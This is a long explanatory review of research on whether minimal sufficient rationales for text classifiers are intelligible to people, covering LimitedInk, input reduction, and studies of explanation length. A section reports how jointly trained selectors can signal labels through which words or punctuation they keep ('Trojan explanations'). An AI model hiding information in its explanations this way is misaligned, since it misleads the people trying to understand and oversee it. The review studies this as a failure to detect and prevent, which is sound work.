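Shen and colleagues also report a significance test (*p* = 0.02), which compares the labels people chose, with "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 2, rather than how often they were right. The average was 1.24 for LimitedInk and 1.32 for random text. Two groups of readers can differ in how often they answer "negative" and still be equally accurate, so the result doesn't prove that the shortest rationales were worse than random text.

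The standard deviations of those answers are also odd. If every answer is 1 or 2, the standard deviation is highest when the answers split evenly, and even then it can't be much above 0.5. The published values are 0.71 for LimitedInk and 0.54 for random text, so some answers must have had another value.

The likely source is a third button, "It's an Empty Input", which the screen offered in addition to "positive" and "negative", with a note that empty reviews usually come from data-processing errors. If this answer counted as 0, the published averages and standard deviations imply that readers chose it for 16% of LimitedInk's shortest rationales and 4% of the random texts.

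Precision and recall allow a separate check. If 50 reviews were positive and 50 negative, LimitedInk's readers at a length of 10% recognised 28 of the negative ones (56%). Since 66% of their "negative" answers were correct, they gave about 42.4 such answers in total. The same calculation gives 41.4 "positive" answers, which leaves 16.2 out of 100 that were neither, compared with 4.4 for random text. Shen and colleagues don't describe how they coded the third button, so this is still an inference, but two calculations from different published numbers give the same shares. By the second calculation, the share for LimitedInk drops to about 5% at a length of 20% and to almost nothing from 30% upwards.

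At 10%, readers who chose a sentiment were right about 68% of the time with LimitedInk and 66% with random text, practically a tie. LimitedInk's deficit in the table comes from readers who chose neither sentiment. Some may have found the fragments so meaningless that they pressed the button for an empty review. Or the software may have displayed next to nothing for some reviews, in which case part of the result is due to a fault in LimitedInk and has little to do with brevity. Pay may have contributed too, since an assignment paid 20 cents for roughly 1,100 words of broken text, and pressing that button was quick.

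So the experiment supports the claim that 10% rationales were no more informative than random text, but not the stronger claim that they were less informative.

### What "shortest" meant

The paper's title refers to the shortest rationales, but in the experiment these were the shortest of five preset lengths. The smallest set of words that keeps a model's output differs from review to review. It might be two words for one review and a third of the text for another, so a fixed 10% would be too long for the first and too short for the second. Its average size also varies greatly with the method used to find it, as it did when Bassan and colleagues compared their network with Anchors. Shen and colleagues' readers never saw the kind of rationale that a search for the smallest sufficient set would return.

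It's also unclear whether LimitedInk's shortest rationales were enough for the model itself. Shen and colleagues give classification scores only for the best length, which was 50% for film reviews, and don't say whether the version trained at 10% also had to label all 100 reviews correctly. If it did, the classifier got every review right from words that let people label only around 60% correctly, and a model needs far fewer words than a person does. If it didn't, some of those rationales may have misled the classifier too.

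Each length also came from a separately trained version of the model, so the 10% rationale isn't just the most important fifth of the 50% rationale. The version trained to select 10% may simply have learned less well under such a tight limit. A cleaner test of length would rank the words of a review once and cut the same list at several points.

Since the model was right about all 100 reviews, a reader could get a perfect score without learning when the model fails. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) describes this risk for prediction tests in general. People may give the answer they believe to be true, and the researcher then credits the explanation. As a remedy, the paper tests including poor models and misleading sentences, so that the model's answer and the sensible answer differ.

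Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only LimitedInk, and only on film reviews. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment, with the same texts or others. Several studies are relevant to parts of it, and the closest is an older one.

### Ten words and twenty

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used film reviews from the same source. Crowd workers saw each whole review with the top 10 or 20 words from a single ranking highlighted, and guessed the label that a small neural network had given it. The sample deliberately included many reviews that the model had got wrong, and the instructions warned the workers about this. A second task used messages from two online newsgroups, one on Christianity and one on atheism.

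Nguyen published the results separately for each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. Pooled by number of judgements, they come to:

| Words chosen by | Films, 10 words | Films, 20 words | Newsgroups, 10 words | Newsgroups, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 53% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 altered copies | 79% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 86% | 84% | 75% | 77% |
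| Deleting each word in turn | 88% | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Gradients | 86% | 85% | 77% | 81% |

People who saw ten words, about 1.4% of an average film review, correctly predicted the model's label 86% to 88% of the time with the three better methods. Shen and colleagues' readers saw about 73 words and were right about 60% of the time. Very short rationales can therefore work, at least for this model and in this format.

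Nguyen's workers could read the whole review, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because most seem to have gone by the highlights. In the row for chance, where ten random words were highlighted, workers guessed correctly on only 65% of the reviews that the model had rightly labelled positive and 48% of those it had rightly labelled negative. Anyone who had read these reviews carefully would have done much better. The words highlighted in the other rows must therefore have been informative themselves.

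The model is a more likely reason. Nguyen observes that single words are often predictive in these tasks, and a short list of words is enough to explain a small network that relies on words such as "terrific". LimitedInk uses BERT, which represents each word in context, and LimitedInk's continuity penalty favours phrases over the strongest isolated words.

Doubling the number of words to 20 made little difference. Three of the four methods did slightly worse on film reviews, and three did slightly better on newsgroup messages. Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but the pattern fits another of Nguyen's results. When gradients were used to rank the words, changing the network's label took deleting 6% of a film review on average, compared with 22% of a newsgroup message. Readers probably need to see more words when the evidence is spread over more of them.

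The choice of words mattered more than their number. When Nguyen replaced two of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones, people's accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, and with eight replaced it was 65%. The six-word human rationales that Vafa and colleagues collected were also well chosen, and the people guessing could see how far apart the words were. Shen and colleagues hid that spacing with random ellipses.

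### When the rest of the text is there

Hiding the rest of the review isolates the effect of the rationale, but few people would use a rationale that way. In practice, a rationale usually appears as highlights in a text the reader can check. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. Workers had to decide, for instance, whether a scientific abstract described a study of technology for online social interaction, and some saw the abstract with passages highlighted.

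Highlights cut the median decision time on long abstracts, shown six to a page, by 44%, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1. Median accuracy was 67% with or without them. The highlights also made the job look easier, since 41% of workers who opened the highlighted version submitted answers, compared with 23% of those who opened the plain-text version.

Most of those highlights came from people, and two researchers had checked their quality. Misleading highlights made workers' answers worse. In one condition, where two-thirds of the abstracts had unhelpful highlights, answers on abstracts with misleading ones scored an F1 of 0.18, compared with 0.72 for workers who saw no highlights. When Ramírez and colleagues used three language-processing systems to choose the passages, only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the system and task, and accuracy didn't improve.

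These workers were judging the text, not predicting a model's output. Still, the result suggests that short rationales may save people time by helping them find the right place in the text, even if they can't replace it. Shen and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this benefit because it measured accuracy and confidence but not time. Rationales save time this way only if they point to the right place, and they don't help a reader who relies on them alone.

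### Newer models

The closest thing to a follow-up on recent language models uses another model as the reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted how three open-weight models would answer a question about a passage. For each prediction, it received the passage, the answering model's response to an earlier question about it, and a statement naming either the one to three words or the one to three sentences that had mattered most for that response. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

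Naming the most important word changed prediction accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points. Naming three sentences instead of one increased the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, but naming three words still helped little.

However, more text didn't always help. When the statement named the most important sentence and then the most important words as well, the average gain was only 8.6 points. For this reader, the unit of text mattered more than the amount, since a sentence provides context that a list of words lacks.

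GPT-5-mini had the full passage in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show what a reader could recover from the rationale alone. Whether people would gain from the same explanations is also an open question, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* acknowledges.

*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) showed eight participants the words that a classifier treated as predictive of fake reviews. The words confused all eight, and one "couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted". Participants came up with their own explanations, which differed from person to person and often had nothing to do with the classifier. When the researchers added a language model's conjectures about the broader patterns behind the words, all eight began to reason about those patterns instead of guessing word by word.

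## Why can words that are enough for the model be too few for a person?

A classifier outputs an answer for any input. It can be 90% confident about a single word, because ordinary training never teaches it to treat a single word as incomplete input. A person who gets the same word can see that most of the text is missing. Many nonsensical rationales come from this difference. Others come from how a method chooses words, or from what a short selection leaves out.

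### Confident answers to broken questions

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a method called input reduction. Greedy rationalization builds a rationale up from nothing, while input reduction starts with the full text and keeps deleting the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A word's importance is the drop in confidence when that word alone is missing:

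importance of word *i* = *f*(*y* | *x*) − *f*(*y* | *x* without word *i*)

Here *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer *y* on the text *x*. Calculating importance exactly requires a separate run of the model for every word, so Feng and colleagues estimated it from gradients, which led to the same deletions. To find the shortest possible result, they used beam search, which follows several sequences of deletions at once.

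They tried this on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and they shortened only the question, to an average of 2.27 words. In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first one (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), and they shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.50 words. In VQA, the model answers a question about a picture, and they shortened only the question, to an average of 2.30 words.

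In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" is cut to the single word "did", the model still gives the right answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also showed workers a reduced text beside a random selection of the same number of words and asked which they preferred. The table includes results from repeating these tests after a change to the models, described below. SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages.

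| Task | Full text | Reduced | Reduced, second round | Preferred to random | Preferred to random, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |

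On entailment examples, people did worse with the reduced sentence than they would have by guessing among the three labels. Their score on neutral examples hardly changed, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when a sentence says too little to judge. Feng and colleagues describe the choice between reduced and random text as almost even, which is fair for SQuAD and most of SNLI but less so for VQA.

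In one example, a model is asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" about a paragraph which says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model answers "Stanford University", with a confidence of 0.90 in the start of the answer and 0.89 in the end. The first word removed from the question is "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays around 0.9 even when only "Where did practice Super?" is left. Its confidence falls to 0.40 and 0.50 only when "Where" is removed too, and the answer stays the same.

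Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer on complete examples, but never for having low confidence on incomplete ones. Stopping training earlier didn't help, since versions of the SQuAD model saved during training gave similar reductions.

They therefore trained the models further, both to answer complete examples correctly and to spread their probability as evenly as possible over the answers when given reduced ones. (Vafa and colleagues' further training of GPT-2 did nearly the opposite, since it taught the model to predict well from incomplete text.) Accuracy on complete SQuAD questions went from 77.41% to 78.03%, and the average reduced question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did".

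Feng and colleagues then tested people again (the second round in the table). Readers improved most on SQuAD, by 20 points, but still scored 29 points lower than on full questions. On entailment, they barely matched guessing. So overconfidence explains part of the gap between the model and the reader, but correcting it didn't make the shortest texts easy to understand.

### A code in the choice of words

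The models in those experiments did not choose their own words. A model that selects its rationale before it answers can fail in another way, because its selector can signal the label through which words it selects.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a code made of punctuation. Suppose every beer review contains a comma and a full stop. When the selector identifies a review as positive, such as "Deep amber, thick foam.", it keeps only the full stop. For a negative review, such as "Cloudy, no foam.", it keeps only the comma. The classifier learns that a lone full stop means positive and a lone comma means negative, and it is right every time, but the reader sees only a punctuation mark.

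A penalty on length encourages this. Suppose each word or symbol in the rationale adds 0.01 to the loss. Keeping "thick foam" or "no foam", with an average prediction error of 0.05, gives a loss of 0.05 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.07 per review. The code uses one symbol and has no prediction error, so its loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a general version. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input features as labels, and that the penalty rises with every feature kept. Under these conditions, a selector and a classifier trained together minimize their training objective by keeping at most one feature per example. The proof assigns each label its own position in the input. The selector predicts the label and keeps whatever feature is in that position, and the classifier identifies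 the label from the position alone.

An experiment with handwritten digits produced almost exactly this. A method called L2X kept one pixel of each image, and its classifier named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to a separate classifier, which had trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so it had no code to learn. It was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would be. Training on half-visible images may have left it poor at judging a single pixel, but no single pixel could identify a digit 96% of the time without a code. LimitedInk, the model in Shen and colleagues' reading experiment, also trains its two parts together and draws its words in much the same way as L2X, so its design does not rule out a code.

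Jethani and colleagues' own method trains the classifier on random selections, so that it can't learn to infer the label from the selector's choices. On digits, the method's accuracy was 93.8% with its own classifier and 86.7% with the separate one. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. This method's average rank was 1.08, while the three methods that train the selector and classifier together had average ranks from 2.29 to 3.57.

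The evidence for codes is less direct in text. On reviews of a beer's appearance, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* found that a model with Lei and colleagues' design tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". The paper suggests that the two networks may have divided the colours into positive and negative ones. Some of these words could be real evidence of a reviewer's opinion, though, since drinkers like some colours more than others.

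Stronger evidence comes from a variant whose selector first predicts the label and then picks about eight words. A classifier scored 87.0% from those words, against 87.1% from the whole review. Another classifier, trained on the words left over, scored 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the eight words were removed at random. The selector had therefore removed no more of the evidence than chance would have, yet its eight words were nearly as good as the full text. The classifier must have inferred the label largely from which words the selector chose. To prevent this, the paper penalises the selector whenever the leftover words predict the label well, which lowered their score to 73.6% and the rationale's to 85.3%.

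Jacovi and Goldberg call explanations that carry information in such unexpected ways "Trojan explanations". Besides testing word positions, they tried to predict a model's decisions from the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in its rationales. For Lei and colleagues' design on IMDB film reviews, they were right 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when they used the same counts from the full reviews. This signal is weak, but a reader wouldn't know it was there.

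Researchers are still studying this problem. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows that a selector that picks a word more often for one label than for others can create a link between the word and that label that doesn't exist in the original data. The paper's method uses deliberate attacks to find such links and trains the classifier to ignore them.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first answers from the full text and a selector then looks for words that lead to the same answer. This prevents codes, because a code can't influence a decision the model has already made. But it still allows nonsense such as "did", which would pass this test because the SQuAD model had answered the full question before anyone shortened it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also train their classifier on partly hidden text and look for words that explain why it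 chose one answer over another.

### Context left behind

Some short rationales make sense to a reader but suggest the wrong label. In one of Feng and colleagues' SNLI examples, the first sentence is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly labels the pair a contradiction, and it gives the same label, with a confidence of 0.71, when only "dancing" remains of the second sentence. A person would choose entailment for the shortened pair, because the people in the first sentence are dancing and the conflicting words, "Two man", are gone. After the further training, the shortest version was "two man dancing", which keeps the words that conflict with the first sentence.

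Negation causes a similar problem. A beer reviewer wrote "no head, no lacing", meaning that the beer had no foam and left none on the glass. The rationale from Lei and colleagues' design kept both uses of "no" but dropped "head" and "lacing". A rationale can also make the opposite error, keeping "life-affirming" but dropping the "not" that negates it.

Missing grammar is less of a problem for readers than missing content. *FrugalPrompt* points out that research on language suggests people can often recover the meaning of "telegraphic" text, which leaves out small grammatical words. For example, the telegraphic "No head" is clear, but "No" is unclear without the noun.

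A rationale can also omit the part of the input that determines which other parts matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. The model might use a heart scan if the patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin result to choose one of the two images and then keep only that image. The kind of image is enough for the classifier to apply the right rule, so keeping the troponin result would only add to the length penalty. A doctor who is shown only the scan can't tell that it was used because of the blood test.

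Jethani and colleagues prove that selectors trained this way do best when they leave out such deciding features. In artificial data where one number always determined which others mattered, three methods of this kind kept that number in only 24% to 62% of cases, while the researchers' own method always kept it. In a review, a heading such as "Smell:" could work the same way by determining which sentences count towards a rating.

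### Many rationales, one on display

Suppose a review contains five words of praise, and a classifier labels it positive whenever at least two of them remain. Each of the ten possible pairs is then a shortest sufficient rationale.

Someone would have to delete four of the five words to change the label, but a reader who sees only one pair may conclude that the label depends on those two words and that deleting either would change it. The pair doesn't show the role of the other three words, or that the method had ten pairs to choose from.

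Such ties are common in practice. Feng and colleagues' beam search often found several reduced versions of a text with the same minimum length. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, two people read beer reviews without the words that Lei and colleagues' design had selected. They still guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time, and in more than half of cases they thought the remaining words were enough to judge by.

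Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a rationale that is enough for the model can be too short for someone who wants to dispute its decision. A review of a book holder calls it "nice", "strong" and "sturdy" but also "a little too expensive", and a classifier labels it positive. If the rationale is only "nice", nobody can tell from it whether sturdiness affected the label.

Explanations of a network's internal workings have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that any valid explanation may do if it only has to help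 people predict or control a network, but that someone who wants to know how the network really works will find it harder to accept several incompatible answers.

### Is the model at fault?

A nonsensical rationale may accurately describe a nonsensical model, as "Iran" did for the negative film review. Feng and colleagues take this view of the team name "Broncos". A method that scores each word by deleting it would not highlight the name, and they consider this omission "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

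The "Broncos" case supports this argument well because the question was still nearly complete. The model gave the name little weight when every other word was present. Anyone could check this with an ordinary question, such as where the Panthers practised. If the model still answered "Stanford University", it would have a fault that affects real users, and a rationale without "Broncos" would have been an accurate sign of it.

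The argument is much weaker for "did". By that point the model had processed a series of broken sentences, and its sensitivity to each word can change sharply from one to the next. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, deleting one other word changes "advertisement" from the most important word in the question to the least important. A word that remains at the end was important in the last few fragments, but it may have had little influence on the answer to the full question.

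The further training supports the same conclusion. It more than doubled the length of the reduced SQuAD questions and left accuracy on full questions almost unchanged. It could have changed how the models handle full questions without affecting their accuracy, but the simplest explanation is that "did" was enough because nobody had trained the model on questions like "did", not because it normally answers questions that way.

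However, when Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests that one network's odd reactions to broken text are not the only reason the fragments work. Both models had probably learned the same cues from the same data, since the people who wrote SNLI's sentences left patterns that often reveal the label without the first sentence.

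So the model is at fault when it also relies on a word in complete, natural text, for instance when swapping that word for another changes the answer. If the only evidence is that the model gives the same answer to a fragment, the rationale describes how the model behaves on text that no user would write.

### Fragments and current models

Feng and colleagues' networks date from 2017, but recent language models answer from damaged text too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them, from GPT-4o to Grok 4.7, on the same kind of task as SNLI. They removed every noun from both sentences and calculated how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

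share kept = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance)

On MNLI, an older dataset, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to about 68%, where guessing gives 33%. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer giveaway patterns. The reasoning model, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%).

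To test whether the models had memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new examples from text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept less of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples than on the others. The models therefore use small grammatical words as cues, even in examples that can't have been in their training data.

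Yet the same models were right 93% to 98% of the time on the complete examples without those cues, so they can solve the task without the shortcut when they have the full text. A model that answers "contradiction" when given only "not" may not have used the word this way when it had both sentences. The new examples were few and easy, and a single volunteer had checked most of them, but the difference between the two styles was consistent.

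Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that damaged text can push a model towards one default answer, which is a problem for any test of sufficiency. When the nouns were removed from the text, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% to 99% of examples in three datasets. If such a model's original answer was the default one, almost any fragment counts as "sufficient", and the shortest rationale may contain next to nothing.

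A model can also answer from a fragment by working out what is missing. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All of them did better than guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow. Given the options of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model got the question wrong.

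In other cases the models tried to guess the missing question. When they did this on the science set and chose the right option, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose the wrong one. The models may have seen some of these tests in training. But if a model can reconstruct a question from its options, the fragment is meaningful to the model, though a reader who knows less about the subject could still find it useless.

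Most fragments aren't enough for a model, however. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, test questions with words removed by a fixed rule. Removing only articles, prepositions and other small grammatical words lowered accuracy, and several models wrote longer answers to the shortened questions. When only nouns and numbers were left, accuracy collapsed. Part of that collapse may be due to the limit on answer length, which also fell, from 400 tokens for full questions to 20 at the strictest level.

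These results are compatible with those from input reduction. A fixed rule removes the same kinds of words from every question, whether or not the model needs them, while a search deletes only words the model can do without. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran such a search, the two largest models could do without 86% and 79% of the worked example on average, and the smallest without 52%. Size wasn't the only factor, because a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters could do without more of the example than a Mistral model with 24 billion. If stronger models generally need fewer words, the shortest rationale will become even less informative for readers as models improve, because readers will still need as many words as before.

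## Do people prefer short explanations, and do they work better with them?

Even if people need more words than a model does, they might still like short explanations. Changing an explanation's length can improve how much people like it, how quickly they read it, how much they trust it or how often they get the right answer with it, without affecting the other three. Most of the experiments on this used diseases, everyday events, written rules or the reasons of software agents, not words highlighted in a text, so their results only suggest how people might react to a short rationale.

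### One disease or two

Psychologists often measure how simple an explanation is by counting its causes, not its words. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels". One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. 96% of the students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

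That may just be good reasoning. If the three diseases are equally common and fairly rare, Treda is more likely to have one than two. Among the students who chose the single disease, 39% gave this kind of reason.

Lombrozo therefore gave another 144 students the number of aliens with each disease, out of a population of 750. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had the second disease and 620 had the third. If the diseases occur independently, the probabilities are:

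one disease: 50/750 = 0.07

two diseases: 610/750 × 620/750 = 0.67

When two diseases were ten times as likely as one, more than a third of the 18 students who saw these numbers still chose one. Across all eight versions, the students as a group chose as if they had started out believing that one disease was four times as likely as two, and then correctly adjusted for the numbers. For example, if two diseases were actually twice as likely, this starting belief would make the odds 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1 in favour of one disease. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the 69% of students who solved a separate problem requiring the same multiplication were only slightly more likely than the others to choose two diseases.

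In later experiments, students who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common the disease in it was. Students stopped preferring a single disease when the numbers made it clear that two were more likely. So a preference for fewer causes can change what people believe. If the same is true of rationales, people who see a single highlighted word might overestimate its influence on the model's output. But Lombrozo's students chose between causes, and a rationale with fewer words doesn't necessarily suggest fewer causes.

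### When more causes seem better

People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites research on everyday events in which psychologists collected answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People rated the answers with more causes as better. Longer answers also got higher ratings, but this link disappeared when the analysis accounted for how well written the answers seemed.

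Real answers differ in many ways, so the psychologists then wrote two explanations for each of six questions and joined them to make a third. One question was why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted rural families and ethnic minorities, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines. Of the 90 participants, 75 rated the joined explanations higher on average than the single ones. The joined version never scored worse than either of its parts, even when it had more causes than people had said a good answer should include. It was also about twice as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more causes from that of more text.

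An extra cause has a different effect in each task. Lombrozo's students had to decide which diseases Treda had, and each additional disease was another claim that could be false. One disease was enough to guarantee both symptoms, so a second explained nothing more. People who rated the explanations about China weren't choosing between causes and may have assumed that all of them were real. Each cause made the population growth seem harder to avoid. They liked an explanation that mentioned a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly.

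The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults with three arrangements. They strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda. The preference was modest when there was a single effect that either one cause or two together could produce, and it reversed in the third arrangement. According to *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, people count only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained, so a disease that brings on a second disease is as simple as one disease alone.

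*Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) found that people preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones, and more strongly when a cause always had its effect than when chance was involved. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If they are right, a two-word explanation might satisfy a reader who thinks sentiment classification is simple but not convince one who thinks it is complicated.

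### The stolen milk

A longer explanation can also be more useful, whether or not people like it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge an explanation by how much it helps the listener achieve a goal. In one of their examples, Bob comes home and finds some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both of them drank it, and he wants to confront whoever did. Their roommate Alice knows that both did. Harding and colleagues assign these payoffs to Bob's options:

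| Bob confronts | Only Charlie drank it | Only Dana drank it | Both drank it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Bob considers the three possibilities equally likely and infers nothing from what Alice leaves out. If she says only that Charlie took the milk, he can rule out Dana acting alone. Confronting Charlie and confronting both now have the same expected payoff, 0.5. If he chooses between these options at random, he averages 0.5, since both are in fact guilty. If Alice names both, he confronts both and gets 1.

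Harding and colleagues subtract a cost for the effort of producing and understanding a message:

value of a message = usefulness to the listener − cost

So Alice should give the longer answer unless the second name costs more than 0.5.

The short answer is even worse if Bob assumes that Alice would have mentioned Dana if Dana were guilty, because he then confronts only Charlie and gets 0. Such an assumption is often reasonable. In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. When Alice says that Charlie is cross because Bob was late, Bob can infer that the birthday isn't the problem, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it.

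Readers can't safely make that inference from a shortest rationale. Either roommate could have emptied the carton alone, so a search for the smallest sufficient reason would return one name and drop the other. A reader who treats the result like Alice's answer will think Dana is innocent. Similarly, a reader who sees only "nice" highlighted in the book-holder review may conclude that "sturdy" made no difference to the label.

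The second name matters less if Bob already suspects Dana. If he knows that Dana usually takes his milk and Charlie rarely does, hearing "Charlie took the milk" will lead him to think that both probably did. The right length therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Harding and colleagues reach these conclusions with a mathematical model and invented payoffs, and their explanations name causes rather than highlight words. The argument applies to highlighted words when a reader's decision, such as whether to dispute a label, depends on a word the rationale omits.

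### What slows people down

Longer explanations usually take longer to use, but some kinds of length add far more time than others. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested this with sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, it wants dairy or vegetables. People saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

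Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, added two tasks to the experiment. In one, people used the rules to choose a recommendation themselves. In the other, they decided whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was good. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 367 who met their standards, mainly by passing a set of practice questions.

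The next table shows estimates of how much time each kind of complexity added. Each estimate is the published effect per unit multiplied by the range tested in the experiment. The times come only from correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rules instead of 2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| 5 terms in each rule's recommendation instead of 2 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
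| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | 23.5 | 24.2 |
| Defining a concept separately instead of spelling it out in the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| Each condition appears 5 times instead of 2 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

New concepts and separate definitions had statistically significant effects in both versions, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The number and length of the rules had a significant effect in only one version. Lage and colleagues write that this was the food version, but the *p*-values in their table are much lower for medicine, so they probably switched the labels.

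A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, the first line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule uses "windy". People were faster when the rules repeated the full phrase, although both teams had expected such definitions to save time. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Naming a long phrase can therefore make an explanation slower to use, even when it shortens the individual rules.

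None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so they may have avoided mistakes by taking longer. The practice questions had also removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes. Someone in a hurry might make more errors with a long explanation rather than take longer.

Lage and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. People predicted a house-price model's output less accurately when its explanation was longer, but more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand how it worked.

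People also rated how hard each explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each extra rule raised the rating by about 0.05 points, and each extra concept raised it by 0.18 points for medicine and 0.25 for food. The ratings closely followed response times. Lage and colleagues caution that crowd workers earn more per hour when a task is quick, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

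### How many concepts are too many?

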